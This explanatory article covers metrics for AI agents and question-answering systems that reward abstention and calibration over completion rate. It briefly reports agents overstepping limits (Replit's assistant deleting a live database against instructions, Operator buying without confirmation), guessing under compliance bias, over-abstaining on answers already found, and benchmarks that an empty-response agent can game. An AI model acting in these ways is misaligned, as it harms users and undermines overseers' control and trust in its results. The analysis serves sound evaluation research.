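# Evaluation metrics for AI systems that reward abstention and calibration over task completion

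## What completion rate counts and what it hides

Evaluation metrics for AI systems are the numbers that developers and buyers use to compare one system with another and to decide whether a system is good enough to deploy. For a system that answers questions, the usual number is accuracy. For an AI agent, meaning a language model that can use tools such as a web browser, a database or a payment service, it is completion rate:

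completion rate = tasks successfully done ÷ all tasks assigned

A grader determines whether a task counts as complete. The grader is sometimes a person, but more often a program that compares the agent's final answer, or the state of a database after the agent has finished, with a stored solution. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes average task success as the dominant way of evaluating agents. The measure is popular because it is a single number that is easy to understand and that developers can work to raise.

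Completion rate is a poor measure for tasks that a system should not finish. A system can abstain, or decline to answer or act, by saying so, asking for missing information, or handing the case to a person. Completion rate counts both abstentions and mistakes as tasks not done, so a system that lacks the knowledge, evidence or permission to continue does not score better by stopping. Researchers have proposed measures to correct this, including scoring rules that deduct points for errors and checks on whether a system's stated confidence is reliable.

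### Completion rate as a headline figure

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, measures how much coding agents speed up the company's own research, and its best-known results are completion rates. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the figures. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents succeeded without human intervention an estimated 46% of the time in October, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13% to 35%. The estimates also varied widely by type of work, with 79% for watching training runs for problems and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models and serves them to users.

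The estimated 25% success rate on serving-code tasks counts only success without human intervention. It therefore doesn't support the statement, in the news summary attached to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), that agents "fail 75%" of these tasks. The other 75% can include tasks that an agent botched, tasks on which it stopped to ask a sensible question, and tasks that it finished after a researcher stepped in. Researchers often step in. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, which covers an earlier set of OpenAI results, reports that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one intervention.

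The completion rate also depends on which tasks agents are given. OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, and The Rundown AI infers in *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) that better delegation, as well as better models, could explain the rise. Suppose a team splits its work evenly between monitoring tasks and serving-code tasks, and agents succeed at OpenAI's rates of 79% and 25%. The overall rate is 52%. If the team then assigns three monitoring tasks for every serving-code task, the overall rate rises to 65.5% even though the agents haven't improved at either kind of task.

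Excluding unclear outcomes also raises the completion rate. The Rundown AI noted that the success charts in an earlier OpenAI report excluded uncertain outcomes. If 50 of 100 tasks succeed, 30 fail and 20 are unclear, the completion rate is 50% of all assigned tasks, but 62.5% when the unclear cases are excluded. Anyone who quotes a completion rate should say whether it includes the unclear cases.

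Companies also differ in what they count. Anthropic, another AI developer, reported that its Claude models "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026. According to The Rundown AI, leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and the index weights tasks by the human working time they represent. Comparing that 26% with OpenAI's 46% would not show whose agents are better.

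### Four outcomes and a worked example

Every task given to a system ends in one of four ways:

- The system does the task and gets it right.
- The system does the task and gets it wrong.
- The system abstains, and was right to, because it lacked something it needed. This is justified abstention.
- The system abstains on a case that it could and should have handled. This is over-abstention.

Completion rate puts the first outcome in one pile and the remaining three in another.

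Coverage is the share of cases in which a system answers or acts at all. Confidence is the probability a system assigns to its own answer or action being right, and it is the natural basis for deciding when to stop. A decision class is a group of decisions that can go wrong in similar ways, with errors that are similarly serious and similarly hard to reverse. Refunds and file deletions belong to different classes, and an error rate that is acceptable for refunds may be intolerable for deletions.

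Now take two systems, A and B, and give each the same 1,000 tasks. A attempts everything. B abstains on 180.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Coverage | Completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 820 | 180 | 0 | 100% | 82% |
| System B | 780 | 40 | 180 | 82% | 78% |

A's completion rate is four percentage points higher. It gets 40 more tasks right, but also 140 more wrong. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong result does. A may well be the better product for suggesting films, but if the tasks are payments, somebody has to find and reverse 140 more bad ones. Completion rate gives errors and abstentions the same score, whereas an explicit error penalty would score errors lower.

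The totals don't show whether B's 180 abstentions were justified. Suppose B is A with the ability to stop. A would then have got 140 of those 180 tasks wrong and 40 right. If stopping was proper on the 140 and unnecessary on the 40, B has 140 justified abstentions and 40 over-abstentions, which is decent judgement. But a weaker system that stopped on many easy tasks could produce the same totals. To find out which happened, an evaluator has to review the 180 cases, or a sample of them, and decide whether the system had what it needed for each task.

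### How graders go wrong on abstention

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models through nine benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks on which developers compare agents, for a total of 21,730 runs. They also used language models to search logs from several of the benchmarks for behaviour that the scores don't reveal. They point out that benchmarks for web agents give a zero both to an agent that abstains and to one that leaks a user's credit card details online while working on the task. The leak is their illustration of the scoring rule, but they did find in the logs that agents had booked flights with the wrong credit card.

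Their logs also contain cases of excessive caution. AssistantBench, a set of web research errands, instructs agents not to guess. Some models, including Claude Opus 4.1, then gave no answer even after finding the correct information, because they were not sure it was sufficient. This over-abstention lowered their accuracy. But some agents could score higher on the same benchmark by guessing from common patterns than by doing the required search.

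The instructions for abstaining also conflicted. AssistantBench requires a blank reply when the information can't be found, but the scaffold, which is the software around the model that supplies its tools and instructions, required an answer together with a marker set to "false". Some models put their explanation for abstaining where the answer belonged, which reduced both their accuracy and their precision (the quality of the answers they did give). Evaluators who want to count abstentions first need to check that the grader can detect them.

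Graders can also make the opposite mistake and reward an agent for doing nothing. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, examined τ-bench, which tests agents on simulated customer service for an airline and a shop. In τ-bench, 38% of the airline tasks are impossible by design. For example, a customer might ask to change a non-refundable ticket, and a competent agent would check the rules and refuse. But the grader only checks that the database is unchanged, so an agent that returns empty responses passes all of these tasks. It scores 38% on the airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o scored 35%.

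So a buyer who relied on the published measure would have preferred a program that never replies. In the retail half of τ-bench, only 6% of the tasks are impossible, so such a program scores low there. Zhu and colleagues found a related flaw in WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on simulated websites. When the correct answer is "N/A", the language model grader accepts an empty reply.

In the web-agent case, the grader needs at least a third score so that stopping and doing damage get different scores. In the τ-bench case, stopping already earns full marks, but the grader also needs to check the reason for it, including whether the agent consulted the fare rules and told the customer why the answer was no. An easy safeguard for any benchmark is to test an agent that does nothing and report its score beside the others. Zhu and colleagues include baseline comparisons in their checklist for benchmark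 developers, and a reader who had seen the 38% baseline would not have taken 35% for evidence of skill.

### Compliance bias

In most of these cases, agents have an incentive to proceed even when they lack the inputs, evidence or authorisation to do so safely. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) calls this incentive compliance bias.

In one of their test scenarios, a user tells an agent to give Sarah a $500 bonus, but the company has two employees called Sarah. An agent that picks one at random has a 50% chance of paying the right person. With no further exchange, guessing earns an average completion score of 0.5, and stopping to ask earns 0. In general, a guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, and abstaining scores 0, so guessing never does worse on average, however small p is.

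This arithmetic depends on the test ending when the agent stops. If a simulated user answers the question, an agent that asks can still complete the task, and asking may then beat guessing. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian allow for this by claiming only that guessing is "weakly better" under most current scoring, and they use several benchmarks to show where the pressure to guess remains. AgentBench compares the final state of a database with the correct one, so an agent that correctly guessed a missing record number scores the same as one that checked. WebArena limits the number of steps, so an agent that spends steps on verification may run out before it finishes. GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants, scores only the final answer.

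So the "right" column of a results table can also hide guessing. Some of A's 820 successes could be lucky guesses, as in the Sarah example, and a company that deploys A will eventually get guesses that are wrong.

Product teams add to the pressure because, besides success rate, they commonly track turn efficiency, which is how few turns an agent needs per task. Suppose an agent averages six turns, and its developers change it to ask one clarifying question on 30% of tasks. Each question and its reply add two turns, so the average rises to 6.6 and the dashboard shows a 10% loss of efficiency. The figure is the same whether the questions prevented a string of mistaken payments or merely annoyed people who had already given the information. A manager who sees only that figure has a reason to remove the questions.

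There is a good case for compliance bias in benchmarks, since anyone can read the scoring rules. For product metrics, the case rests more on reasoning than on data from companies about how much these figures influence their decisions. Incentives to proceed also don't by themselves explain all of agents' behaviour. In their own tests of agents on when to stop, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian found that some models were too ready to act, while others balked at actions that the user had clearly approved.

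### Why an agent's error can cost more than a wrong sentence

Rabanser and colleagues note that an average success rate does not distinguish a harmless formatting error from the deletion of files. A careful reader can spot a chatbot's factual error and discard it, but an agent has usually changed something by the time anyone looks. Among the incidents Rabanser and colleagues list, Replit's coding assistant deleted a live production database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, bought something without the user's confirmation. Text alone can also do harm when people act on it, and their list includes a New York City government chatbot that gave businesses illegal advice.

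Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian attribute the greater harm partly to actions that can't be undone. An agent can't unsend a message, and submitting a form or completing a payment may have consequences that it can't reverse later. Uncertainty also builds up over a long task, because each step relies on the ones before it. If an agent makes ten independent assumptions, each with a 95% chance of being correct, the chance that all ten are correct is only about 60%.

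The agent's choice to go ahead is also hard to see afterwards. An agent that fills a gap with an assumption typically leaves no record of what it did not know and gives no one a chance to object. If the agent in the bonus example picks the wrong Sarah, the payroll log will show an ordinary $500 payment, and no one can correct the mistake until someone notices it.

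## How a scoring rule decides when guessing pays

Under completion rate, a wrong answer costs no more than an abstention. The simplest correction is to charge for it. An evaluator gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −L for a wrong answer, where L is the error penalty. Over a set of tasks,

score = number right − L × number wrong

The size of L determines how sure a system has to be before answering is worth the risk.

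### From penalty to threshold

Suppose a system has an answer with probability p of being right. If it answers, it earns 1 point with probability p and loses L points with probability 1 − p. Its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × L = p(1 + L) − L

Abstaining scores 0, so answering is better on average only when p(1 + L) is greater than L. Dividing both sides by 1 + L gives

p > L/(1 + L)

The right-hand side is the confidence threshold, t. With L = 1 the threshold is 0.5, so a system should answer when it is more likely to be right than wrong. With L = 3 it is 0.75, and with L = 9 it is 0.9. Solving for L gives L = t/(1 − t), so an evaluator who wants answers only at 95% confidence or more needs a penalty of 19.

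At L = 0 the threshold is 0, so a guess never scores worse than abstaining under completion rate. A small penalty deters only guesses that are very unlikely to be right. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a blind guess is right 25% of the time, and L = 1/3 gives it an average score of zero. A system that can rule out one option has a one-in-three chance of being right, so it still gains by guessing. For the agent that has to pay a bonus to one of two employees called Sarah, picking one at random scores the same on average as stopping when L = 1, and loses a point on average when L = 3.

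The idea is much older than language models. In 1970 C. K. Chow worked out when a recognition system should reject an item instead of classifying it, and the answer was a threshold of this kind. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, gives the general form of Chow's rule, which works for any three rewards as long as a right answer earns the most and a wrong one earns no more than abstaining:

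t = (reward for abstaining − reward for a wrong answer) ÷ (reward for a right answer − reward for a wrong answer)

Rewards of 1, 0 and −L turn this back into L/(1 + L).

Researchers write the same rule in different units, which makes scores easy to misread. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives 1 − t for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, also uses a scale that gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for abstaining. The best decisions are the same under all these versions. But at t = 0.75, a system that always abstains scores 0.75 on the last scale, so a seemingly good score of 0.6 is worse than never answering. Differences between systems also look smaller on that scale. At t = 0.9, even a perfect system scores only 0.1 more than one that always abstains.

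The rule creates an incentive, but as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* points out, it does not ensure that a model accurately estimates its own chance of being right. A model that is 60% likely to be right but estimates 95% will keep answering at L = 9 and lose an average of three points per answer.

### Scoring systems A and B

On the same 1,000 tasks, system A got 820 right and 180 wrong, and the more cautious system B got 780 right and 40 wrong. Their scores depend heavily on the penalty:

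| Error penalty L | Threshold t | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 820 | 780 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 640 | 740 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 280 | 660 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −800 | 420 |

A and B tie when 820 − 180L = 780 − 40L, which gives L = 40/140, or about 0.29. The matching threshold is 22%. If B is A with the ability to decline tasks, then A succeeds on 40 of the 180 tasks that B declines, which is also 22%. B scores higher than A whenever the threshold is above that success rate.

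A negative score means that a system would have done better by abstaining on every task. A's score turns negative at L = 4.6 and B's at L = 19.5. In general, a system scores above zero only if its accuracy on the tasks it attempts is above t. That accuracy is 82% for A and 95% for B.

### Setting the penalty from real costs

A company that knows what its errors and abstentions cost can calculate L instead of picking it. Rearranging Chow's rule gives

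L = (cost of an error − cost of an abstention) ÷ (cost of an abstention − cost of a right answer)

Suppose an agent approves refunds. A right decision costs nothing extra, a wrong one costs $45 to find and reverse, and handing a case to staff takes $5 of their time. Compared with a handover, a wrong decision costs $40 more and a right one saves $5, so L = 40/5 = 8 and the agent should act only when it is at least 89% sure. If A and B had their usual results on 1,000 refunds, A's errors would cost $8,100, and B's errors and handovers together would cost $2,700.

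The cost of an abstention is harder to estimate than the cost of an error. Staff also make mistakes, and if they get 2% of the handed-over refunds wrong, each handover costs $5.90 on average, which lowers L to 6.6. Delays and customers who give up add to the cost. If an abstention costs as much as an error, as it might for a service that suggests films, L is zero and guessing is the right policy.

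One penalty also can't suit every use. If the same agent deletes files, and a bad deletion costs $5,000 while a check by a person still costs $5, then L is 999 and the threshold is 99.9%. Testing whether a system is right that often would take thousands of cases, and very few systems would pass. Requiring a person's approval for every deletion is simpler.

A company will rarely get L exactly right, so it helps to know what a mistake costs. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, derive the expected loss from a decision on the wrong side of the threshold:

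expected loss = (1 + L) × |p − t|

Here L and t are the correct values, and in the refund example one point is worth $5. If the company tunes its agent with L = 1 when it should have used 8, the agent will act on a refund that it is 60% likely to get right. Acting costs $18 on average and a handover costs $5, so the agent loses 9 × 0.289 = 2.6 points, or $13. If the company instead sets L at 99, the agent will hand over a refund that it is 95% likely to get right, which loses 0.55 points, or $2.75.

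A wrong decision close to the threshold loses little, so a rough estimate of L is often good enough. When the true threshold is high, setting L too low can lose much more than setting it too high. In this example, an unnecessary handover wastes at most $5, whereas a refund that is certain to be wrong wastes $40.

High penalties also magnify the effect of mistakes in a benchmark's answer key. Ravikumar cites an audit that found errors in an average of 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. A perfect system that was marked wrong on every faulty question would have an accuracy of 93.5%, but at L = 9 it would score only 35 points out of 100. An evaluator using a high penalty should correct the answer key first.

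### Stating the penalty in the question

The makers of a public benchmark can't calculate L this way, because they don't know who will use the models or for what. Most have left it at zero. Ravikumar lists MMLU, HellaSwag (everyday reasoning), HumanEval (coding) and GSM8K (school mathematics) as benchmarks that give no credit for abstaining. GPQA, MMLU-Pro, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam give none either. WildBench is a partial exception, because a language model grades the answers from 1 to 10 and can give some credit for "I don't know". But under its grading guide, a passable answer with invented details may still score higher.

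In a study published in *Nature* in April 2026, Adam Tauman Kalai and colleagues proposed "open rubrics," which include the scoring rule in the question. In their wording, which Moon reproduces, a threshold of 0.75 means that the model should abstain if its probability of being correct is below 75%, and that an abstention counts as 75% correct.

Some exams, such as India's engineering entrance exam, the JEE, and earlier versions of the American SAT, have long deducted marks for wrong answers and told candidates so in the instructions. If the penalty is hidden, developers have to guess how cautious to make a model, and a model that suits L = 1 will do badly at L = 9. If the question states the penalty, one model can in principle adjust to it and do well at every threshold. Evaluators can also add the statement to benchmarks that developers already care about, which may help more than another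 specialist test of hallucination (the invention of plausible falsehoods).

Kalai and colleagues tested four frontier models with open rubrics on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. According to Moon, the models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 (L = 3) and 0.9 (L = 9) all four scored below zero, the score for always abstaining.

SimpleQA also shows how a penalty for wrong answers can reverse a comparison. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) introduced the benchmark, which grades every answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted, so anyone can apply a penalty afterwards. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* gives these rates for two of the company's models. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%.

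o4-mini is two percentage points more accurate than gpt-5-thinking-mini. But at a penalty of L = 1, it scores −51 per 100 questions, against −4 for gpt-5-thinking-mini, which stays ahead at any penalty above about 0.04. Both models would have scored better at L = 1 by never answering, since even gpt-5-thinking-mini was right on only 46% of the questions it attempted.

A model can get negative scores like these because it answers when it should stop, or because the questions are so hard that it has very little to gain by answering. Moon tested 12 versions of small open models, each with between 3 and 8 billion parameters, and all 12 scored below zero at t = 0.75. When made to answer everything, they were right on only 35% to 61% of the questions, so Moon could not tell from the low scores alone whether the models lacked knowledge or made poor decisions about when to answer.

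### Whether models follow a stated threshold

To test the decisions more directly, Moon added a line to the prompt that limited the reply to an answer or the words "I abstain". This raised the average abstention rate at t = 0.75 from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have made the models abstain more, but it lowered the abstention rate by 0.8 percentage points with the added line and by 5.5 points without it.

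Some of the decisions were inconsistent with any fixed estimate of confidence. A model that declines a question at a threshold of 0.5 should also decline it at 0.9. In the worst case, 40% of one version's questions had such inconsistencies.

The models might have been unable to estimate their chances, so Moon showed a model one of its own answers, stated the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. The average score was 0.037 on a scale where 0 means no response to the threshold and 1 means a sharp switch at it. That is far below the score of about 0.22 that a model could have achieved by responding gradually without misplacing the threshold.

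These were small models, and the larger ones in the *Nature* study did become more cautious. But Wang and colleagues found little such caution in models including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini, which they tested on three benchmarks with penalties from 0.1 to 100 stated in the prompt. The models almost never abstained, even at penalties where they should have declined most of the hard questions. Also telling them to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) mainly proposes building such penalties into training, but it also used similar prompts, in which a model could lose 100 points for a wrong answer.

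The wording may explain part of the disagreement. Wang and colleagues stated the penalty in points, so the model had to work out the threshold, while an open rubric states the threshold directly. The two studies also used different models and questions. Models can also be too cautious. Moon cites a test by Kumaran and colleagues in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions even though the instructed threshold was only 10%.

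A rise in abstention is weak evidence that a model is applying the scoring rule, because changing the reply format can raise abstention much more. An evaluator should run the same questions at two or more thresholds and look for any that the model declines at the lower threshold but answers at the higher one.

Developers can also let ordinary software decide whether to answer. The model gives an answer and a confidence, and the software releases the answer only if the confidence is above t. Wang and colleagues tested this on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. At penalties of 10 or more, the scores of all ten models improved, but none rose above zero. GPT-5 nano's score, divided by 1 + L, rose from −0.69 to −0.004, almost exactly the zero it would have scored by never answering.

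The outside threshold's performance depends on the quality of the confidence figures. Moon adjusted the small models' confidence using one set of trivia questions and then applied the threshold to another set. At t = 0.75, the threshold did worse than simply instructing the models to answer or say "I abstain".

Open rubrics also differ from ordinary use because people rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be. Someone who asks when a bridge opened doesn't say how much worse a wrong date would be than no answer. A high score under open rubrics shows that a model can follow a stated threshold, but it is weak evidence of how the model behaves without one. A company can partly address this by putting a threshold in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before each conversation. For a general-purpose chatbot, evaluators should also run the questions with no stated threshold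 and then score the answers under several different penalties.

### Hedged answers

Grading answers as right, wrong or abstained doesn't account for hedging. "It was probably 1932, but check" gets the same mark as a flat "1932", although a reader would treat the two very differently. A partial answer, such as "the 1930s, but I don't know the year", doesn't fit any of the three grades well.

Burns (2025), in *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness*, proposes a score that looks at how a model spreads its probability over all the possible answers, including "I don't know". In its basic form, the Distributional Correctness Score (DCS) is

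DCS = (probability on the right answer − total probability on wrong answers) × (1 − probability on "I don't know")

The score runs from −1, for complete confidence in a wrong answer, to 1, for complete confidence in the right one. Complete confidence in "I don't know" scores 0. If an evaluator multiplies the wrong-answer term by L, and the system must either give a definite answer or abstain, the confidence threshold for answering is the usual L/(1 + L).

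Burns compares two models that both put 40% on the right answer to a multiple-choice question. One puts 59% on wrong answers and 1% on "I don't know", for a DCS of (0.40 − 0.59) × 0.99 = −0.19. The other puts 21% on wrong answers and 39% on "I don't know", for a DCS of (0.40 − 0.21) × 0.61 = 0.12. Both would count as correct under accuracy, since the right option is each model's top choice. DCS also penalises lucky guesses. A model that spreads its probability almost evenly over four options, with 26% on the right one, gets full marks for accuracy but a DCS of −0.47.

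Burns applied the score to six fairly small models on 12 existing benchmarks. On half of the benchmarks, every model had a negative average score. The highest average was 0.19, for Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, where its accuracy was 0.678.

DCS rewards exaggerated confidence, which is a serious weakness in a training target. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a model gives one a 60% chance and the other 40%. If it reports those numbers, it scores 0.2 when the first answer is right and −0.2 when it is wrong, for an average of 0.04. If it reports 100% for the first answer, its average rises to 0.2. Under the basic formula, the best strategy is always to put 100% on the most likely answer if its chance is above 50%, and on "I don't know" if it is below 50%. A developer who trained a model on DCS could therefore remove the hedging that the score is meant to detect.

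Burns accepts that DCS is not a proper scoring rule (one that gives honest probabilities the best expected score). Burns argues that because benchmark questions have definite answers, the score should reward trustworthy behaviour rather than accurate probabilities. That argument is reasonable for comparing finished models that nobody has tuned to the score, but much less convincing once developers start competing on it.

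Computing the score also requires the model's probability for each possible answer, which is practical for multiple-choice tests of open models. The score doesn't work for a chatbot that writes "probably 1932" in a paragraph, so how to score hedging in words remains unsolved.

### Scoring over a range of thresholds

A benchmark that fixes one penalty for wrong answers, as the knowledge test AA-Omniscience does with L = 1, bases its ranking on one view of how bad errors are. Ravikumar proposes publishing scores over a range of thresholds instead, so that readers can look up the ranking that fits how bad errors are for them. Thresholds from 0 up to 1 cover every case, because any sensible set of rewards for correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions reduces to a single value of t.

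To show that this matters, Ravikumar rescored published SimpleQA results for eight models from 2024. The scores below are per 100 questions, and the L = 0 column is ordinary accuracy.

| Model | Wrong | Abstained | L = 0 | L = 1 | L = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 48.1 | 9.2 | 42.7 | −5.4 | −53.5 |
| GPT-4o | 60.8 | 1.0 | 38.2 | −22.6 | −83.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.1 | 35.0 | 28.9 | −7.2 | −43.3 |
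| Claude 3 Sonnet | 19.3 | 75.0 | 5.7 | −13.6 | −32.9 |
| Never answers | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4o ranked second of the eight models on accuracy but sixth at L = 1. At L = 2, o1-preview fell from first to fifth, and Claude 3 Sonnet came first, although it got fewer than 6% of the questions right. Claude 3 Sonnet came first because it lost the fewest points by attempting only a quarter of the questions, not because it knew the most.

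A hypothetical model that never answers scores higher than all eight models at both penalties. o1-preview had the highest accuracy on attempted questions, at 47%, so no model could earn a positive score at a threshold above that. Ravikumar accepts that such a ranking can be correct for making decisions but useless for judging ability, and wants abstention rates reported beside the scores. Including the model that never answers in the table is good practice anyway, because it gives readers a zero baseline.

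The models didn't know the penalty when they answered, so the table shows only how the same answers would score at each L. A model that can adapt might do better if the question stated the threshold. To find out, an evaluator has to run the questions again at each threshold. Rescoring existing answers, by contrast, takes almost no work. Once a developer publishes the shares of right, wrong and abstained answers, anyone can work out the score for any L.

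Leaderboards usually want a single number, and averaging over thresholds can provide one. On the scale where a right answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention t, consider a system that follows its stated confidence p exactly. It answers at every threshold below p and abstains at every threshold above it. Averaged equally over all thresholds from 0 to 1, its score on one question is

average = (1 + y)/2 − (y − p)²/2

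where y is 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer at 90% confidence averages 0.995, and a wrong one 0.095. At 50% confidence the figures are 0.875 and 0.375. The (1 + y)/2 part depends only on whether the answer is right, and the squared part takes away points for the gap between confidence and result. Unlike DCS, this average gives a system no reason to exaggerate, because for a given answer the best p to report is its real chance of being right.

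Weighting all thresholds equally is still a choice about how much errors matter. Half of the average comes from thresholds below 0.5, where the penalty for an error is smaller than the reward for a right answer. A bank testing an agent that makes payments has little use for that half, and should average only over the thresholds that match its own costs.

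## Measuring how well a system chooses what to answer

A score with an error penalty depends both on how much a system knows and on how well it chooses which tasks to attempt. To look at the choice more directly, evaluators pair coverage with selective risk, which is the error rate among only the cases that a system attempts:

coverage = (right + wrong) ÷ all cases

selective risk = wrong ÷ (right + wrong)

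System A has a coverage of 100% and a selective risk of 180/1,000, or 18%. System B has a coverage of 82% and a selective risk of 40/820, or 4.9%. Coverage and selective risk should be reported together, because a system that attempts only one easy task and gets it right has a selective risk of zero.

Selective risk can also account for how bad each error is. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) gives the general definition, which replaces the count of errors with a loss for each answered case. Suppose 39 of B's errors are mistaken payments of $10 and one is a mistaken payment of $10,000. B then loses $12.67 per attempted task, and the $10,000 payment accounts for 96% of the loss.

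### The risk–coverage curve

If a system gives a confidence with each answer, an evaluator can choose its coverage after the fact. The evaluator sets a cut-off, treats every answer below it as an abstention, and works out coverage and selective risk for the rest. Repeating this at many cut-offs traces a risk–coverage curve, an idea that *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) credits to El-Yaniv and Wiener's work of 2010. Suppose A reports a confidence for each of its 1,000 tasks:

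| Confidence cut-off | Right | Wrong | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 820 | 180 | 100% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 780 | 40 | 82% | 4.9% |
| 0.9 | 588 | 12 | 60% | 2% |
| 0.98 | 297 | 3 | 30% | 1% |

The 0.5 row has the same results as B. Raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.9 avoids 28 errors but loses 192 right answers. Raising it further to 0.98 avoids only 9 more errors and loses another 291 right answers. If A's confidence carried no information, the selective risk would stay near 18% at every cut-off and the curve would be flat.

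Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, used the curve to let a user set the error rate in advance. A company that knows its costs can take its cut-off from the threshold formula L/(1 + L), but they argue that meaningful costs are hard to state in many applications, such as a self-driving system that hands control back to the driver. Their procedure sorts test cases by confidence and searches for a cut-off that keeps selective risk below a target with 99.9% probability. The confidence scores need to rank the cases sensibly but don't need to be accurate probabilities.

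One image classifier correctly labeled about 93.5% of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. With a target of 1% error, it answered 78.6% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. With a target of 5%, it answered 96% and got 4.9% of those wrong. The guarantee that errors will stay within the target assumes that new cases come from the same source as the test cases, which is often untrue after deployment.

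Researchers can also use a curve to compare two ways of measuring confidence. On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, Geifman and El-Yaniv tried the network's own highest output value and a method that runs the network repeatedly with parts of it randomly switched off. At 60% coverage, the highest output value gave 10% error and the repeated runs gave over 20%.

The same trade-off appears in language models. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trained a small add-on network to estimate, while a model is working on a mathematics problem, whether it will get the answer right. The model stops if the estimate falls too low. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, a version of Qwen2.5 got 43% right when it answered everything. When it abstained on 90% of the problems with this method, it got 91% of the rest right, compared with 75% for the best alternative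 method.

That is a large improvement in selective risk, but out of 1,000 problems the cautious setting produces 91 right answers and the unrestricted one 430. Running the model cautiously could make sense if a stronger model or a person takes over the 900 problems it leaves unanswered.

### The area under the curve

Researchers comparing many methods usually want one number for the whole curve, most often the area under it. This is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) argue in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that this area gives far too much weight to errors at high confidence. If a system's most confident answer is wrong, its selective risk is 100% after one answer, 50% after two and 33% after three, even if all its other answers are right. An error on its least confident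 answer raises the risk only at full coverage.

They propose averaging a different quantity, generalised risk, which divides by all cases instead of only the answered ones:

generalised risk = wrong answers above the cut-off ÷ all cases

At a cut-off of 0.5, A's generalised risk is 40/1,000, or 4%. An error now adds the same amount at every cut-off that includes it. In the example below, two methods each answer ten questions, ranked from most to least confident.

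| | Wrong answers | Area under the curve | Generalised area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method X | 1st and 10th | 0.303 | 0.11 |
| Method Y | 4th, 5th and 6th | 0.259 | 0.18 |

Y makes more errors than X and is worse at ranking its answers. A randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 43% of the time for Y and 50% for X. Y still scores better on the ordinary area because X's most confident answer is wrong, but X scores better on the generalised area.

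Traub and colleagues found the same reversal with real methods on CIFAR-10, where the ordinary area gave a better score to a method with both lower accuracy and worse ranking. A few very confident errors on ambiguous or mislabelled images decided the result. So the ordinary area can magnify mistakes in the answer key, much as a high error penalty does. When they compared 13 ways of computing confidence on six image datasets, switching to the generalised area changed the top three methods on five of the datasets.

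For answers that are simply right or wrong, the generalised area over a large test set is

generalised area = (1 − r) × a × (1 − a) + (1 − a)²/2

Here a is accuracy when the system answers everything, and r is the probability that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one. With A's accuracy of 82%, perfect ranking gives 0.016 and random ranking gives 0.09. A result of 0.05 would mean r is about 0.77.

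The generalised area is better for comparing methods. A company with a fixed cut-off needs the coverage and selective risk at that cut-off, since both areas average over settings it will never use. Traub and colleagues suggest restricting the area to a relevant range when some levels of risk or coverage clearly don't matter. Generalised risk at a single cut-off should also be reported with coverage, because a system can reduce this risk to zero by declining everything.

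### Abstention precision and recall

Coverage and selective risk treat all abstentions alike. To judge the abstentions themselves, Wen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Know Your Limits*, a survey of research on abstention in language models, list measures borrowed from search engines and medical tests. The most useful are

abstention precision = justified abstentions ÷ all abstentions

abstention recall = justified abstentions ÷ all cases that called for abstention

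If B is A with the ability to abstain, 140 of its 180 abstentions were justified, so its abstention precision is 78%. B should have abstained on those 140 tasks and on the 40 it attempted and got wrong, so its abstention recall is 140/180, which by coincidence is also 78%. B also abstained on 40 of the 820 tasks it could have handled, an over-abstention rate of 4.9%.

System A never abstains, so its recall is zero and its precision is undefined. If it declined every question, its recall would be 100% and its precision 18%. Evaluators need both figures because a system can get perfect recall by never answering, and very high precision by declining only the questions it is almost certain to get wrong.

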